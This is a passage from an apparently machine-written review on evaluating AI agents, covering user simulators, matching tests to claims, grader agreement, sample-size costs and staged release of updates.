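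The choice of reference ranking also matters. *AutoSim* (2026) ranks search systems with a simulated user and compares the result with an official ranking by the US standards institute NIST. On one collection with ten systems, Kendall's τ was 0.56, so about 78% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. The confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 0.85, which is from little better than chance to very good agreement. NIST's ranking is based on judgments of which documents are relevant, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that live users prefer the same systems.

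Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing checks would detect a bad simulator. They replayed real work sessions with a simulated user, then repeated the replays after introducing one of ten faults, such as telling the simulator to approve broken work or to treat one agent more leniently. Four earlier sets of checks caught at most six of the ten faults. None caught the favoritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

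Their own checks caught all ten faults, but they had designed the faults and the checks together. They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. One simulator best reproduced a reference ranking of agents, but a different one behaved most like the users. Developers may therefore need one simulator to choose between agents and another to find out how users will react.

### Matching the test to the claim

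El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, blame much of the confusion about benchmarks on mixing up their purposes. Checking that a change broke nothing is a different job from ranking models for a buyer. For modular systems, four claims need separate evidence:

| Claim | Test | What the evaluator may supply | Comparison | Uncertainty to report | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
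| This component is better | Both components in the same place, with gold inputs and then with real upstream outputs | The same inputs and surrounding system for both | The component it would replace | Interval for the difference on the same cases, over repeated runs | Other upstream components may change the order |
| This system is better in a simulator | Whole tasks in closed loop | The goal and the simulator, but no correct states or history | The current system and one that does nothing | Variation across tasks, runs and simulators | People may behave differently |
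| This system works for users | Randomized trial with the intended users | A situation to act out, if real cases would be unsafe | What people would use without it | Interval across people, for each important group | Real stakes and long-term use |
| This update is safe to release | Regression tests, then a limited live comparison | Nothing that the live system lacks | The version now in use | Worst plausible drop in success and rate of serious failures | Rare or delayed harm |

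The comparison system deserves more attention than it usually gets. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. An agent that scored 45% on those tasks would be only seven percentage points better than one that did nothing. In the medical study, comparison with the control group showed that people were no better off with a model than with a search engine.

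For a claim about users, the number of people matters as much as the number of conversations. In the study by Dou and colleagues, two people sometimes wrote about the same topic with the same assistant. Their ratings differed in 78.5% of these pairs, and by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 41.9%. A thousand conversations with 20 people would therefore leave considerable doubt about how another person would rate the assistant.

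The measure of success can also be wrong. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state. In the comparison of people with 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues found that people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some people may have missed an error in their booking, while others may have received a correct refusal that the check couldn't recognise. Reporting both measures at least shows how often they conflict.

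When human or machine graders judge success, researchers should report how well the graders agree. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected agreement figure. For scores that decide whether a system goes live, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Nobody has tested this threshold against what happens after release. High agreement also can't fix problems in earlier stages of a test, since graders may agree perfectly about conversations with an unrealistic customer.

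### Live tests and staged release

In *SimulatorArena*, a conversation about mathematics cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with the best simulated user. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, if an update lowered an agent's success rate from 64% to 61%. The developer would need about 4,100 conversations with each version, which at those prices would cost about $44,000 with people and $740 with a simulator.

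Live tests are also hard to repeat. The users differ between tests, those who return have learned from earlier conversations, and a customer whose problem is solved can't bring it to the second version of the system. A simulator can run the same goals again after every code change. This makes it useful for regression tests even if its success rates are too high, as long as the change doesn't affect something the simulator handles unrealistically. Semi-online tests of phone agents are similarly useful as a filter before live trials.

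Live tests can do harm, which role-play avoids by removing the consequences. A participant who books the wrong flight in a study loses nothing, but a customer does. A company can limit this harm by releasing an update in stages:

1. The new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the current version's replies. This tests real requests in open loop, because the next message answers the old version.
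2. Staff or paid testers talk to the new version, with its refunds and bookings going to a test database.
3. A small random share of users gets the new version, while the rest keep the current one. Assigning users instead of single conversations prevents someone from meeting both versions.
4. The share grows only if the results stay within limits that the company set in advance. Otherwise everyone goes back to the current version.

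The third stage is the first in which real users respond to the new version with something at stake. It also compares the versions over the same days and the same mix of customers, unlike a comparison with last month's results. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the new version stays within the limits, since a small test will often miss a real drop. If the company can tolerate a loss of 2 points, the whole confidence interval should lie above −2. The new version has to be compared with the current version and not with other updates, as the driving planners showed.

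Serious failures should be counted separately. If none occur in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. For a service with 100,000 conversations a day, that would mean 100 serious failures daily. Expanding the deployment in steps exposes fewer people while evidence accumulates, but a rare failure is still unlikely to show up early.

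Going back to the old version stops further harm and can reverse some of it, such as a wrong booking that the company notices in time, but it doesn't help a patient whom the new version told to stay at home. When one bad answer can do that much harm, the trial with acted scenarios must come before any live release, and a clinician must see the advice given to the first live users before they act on it.
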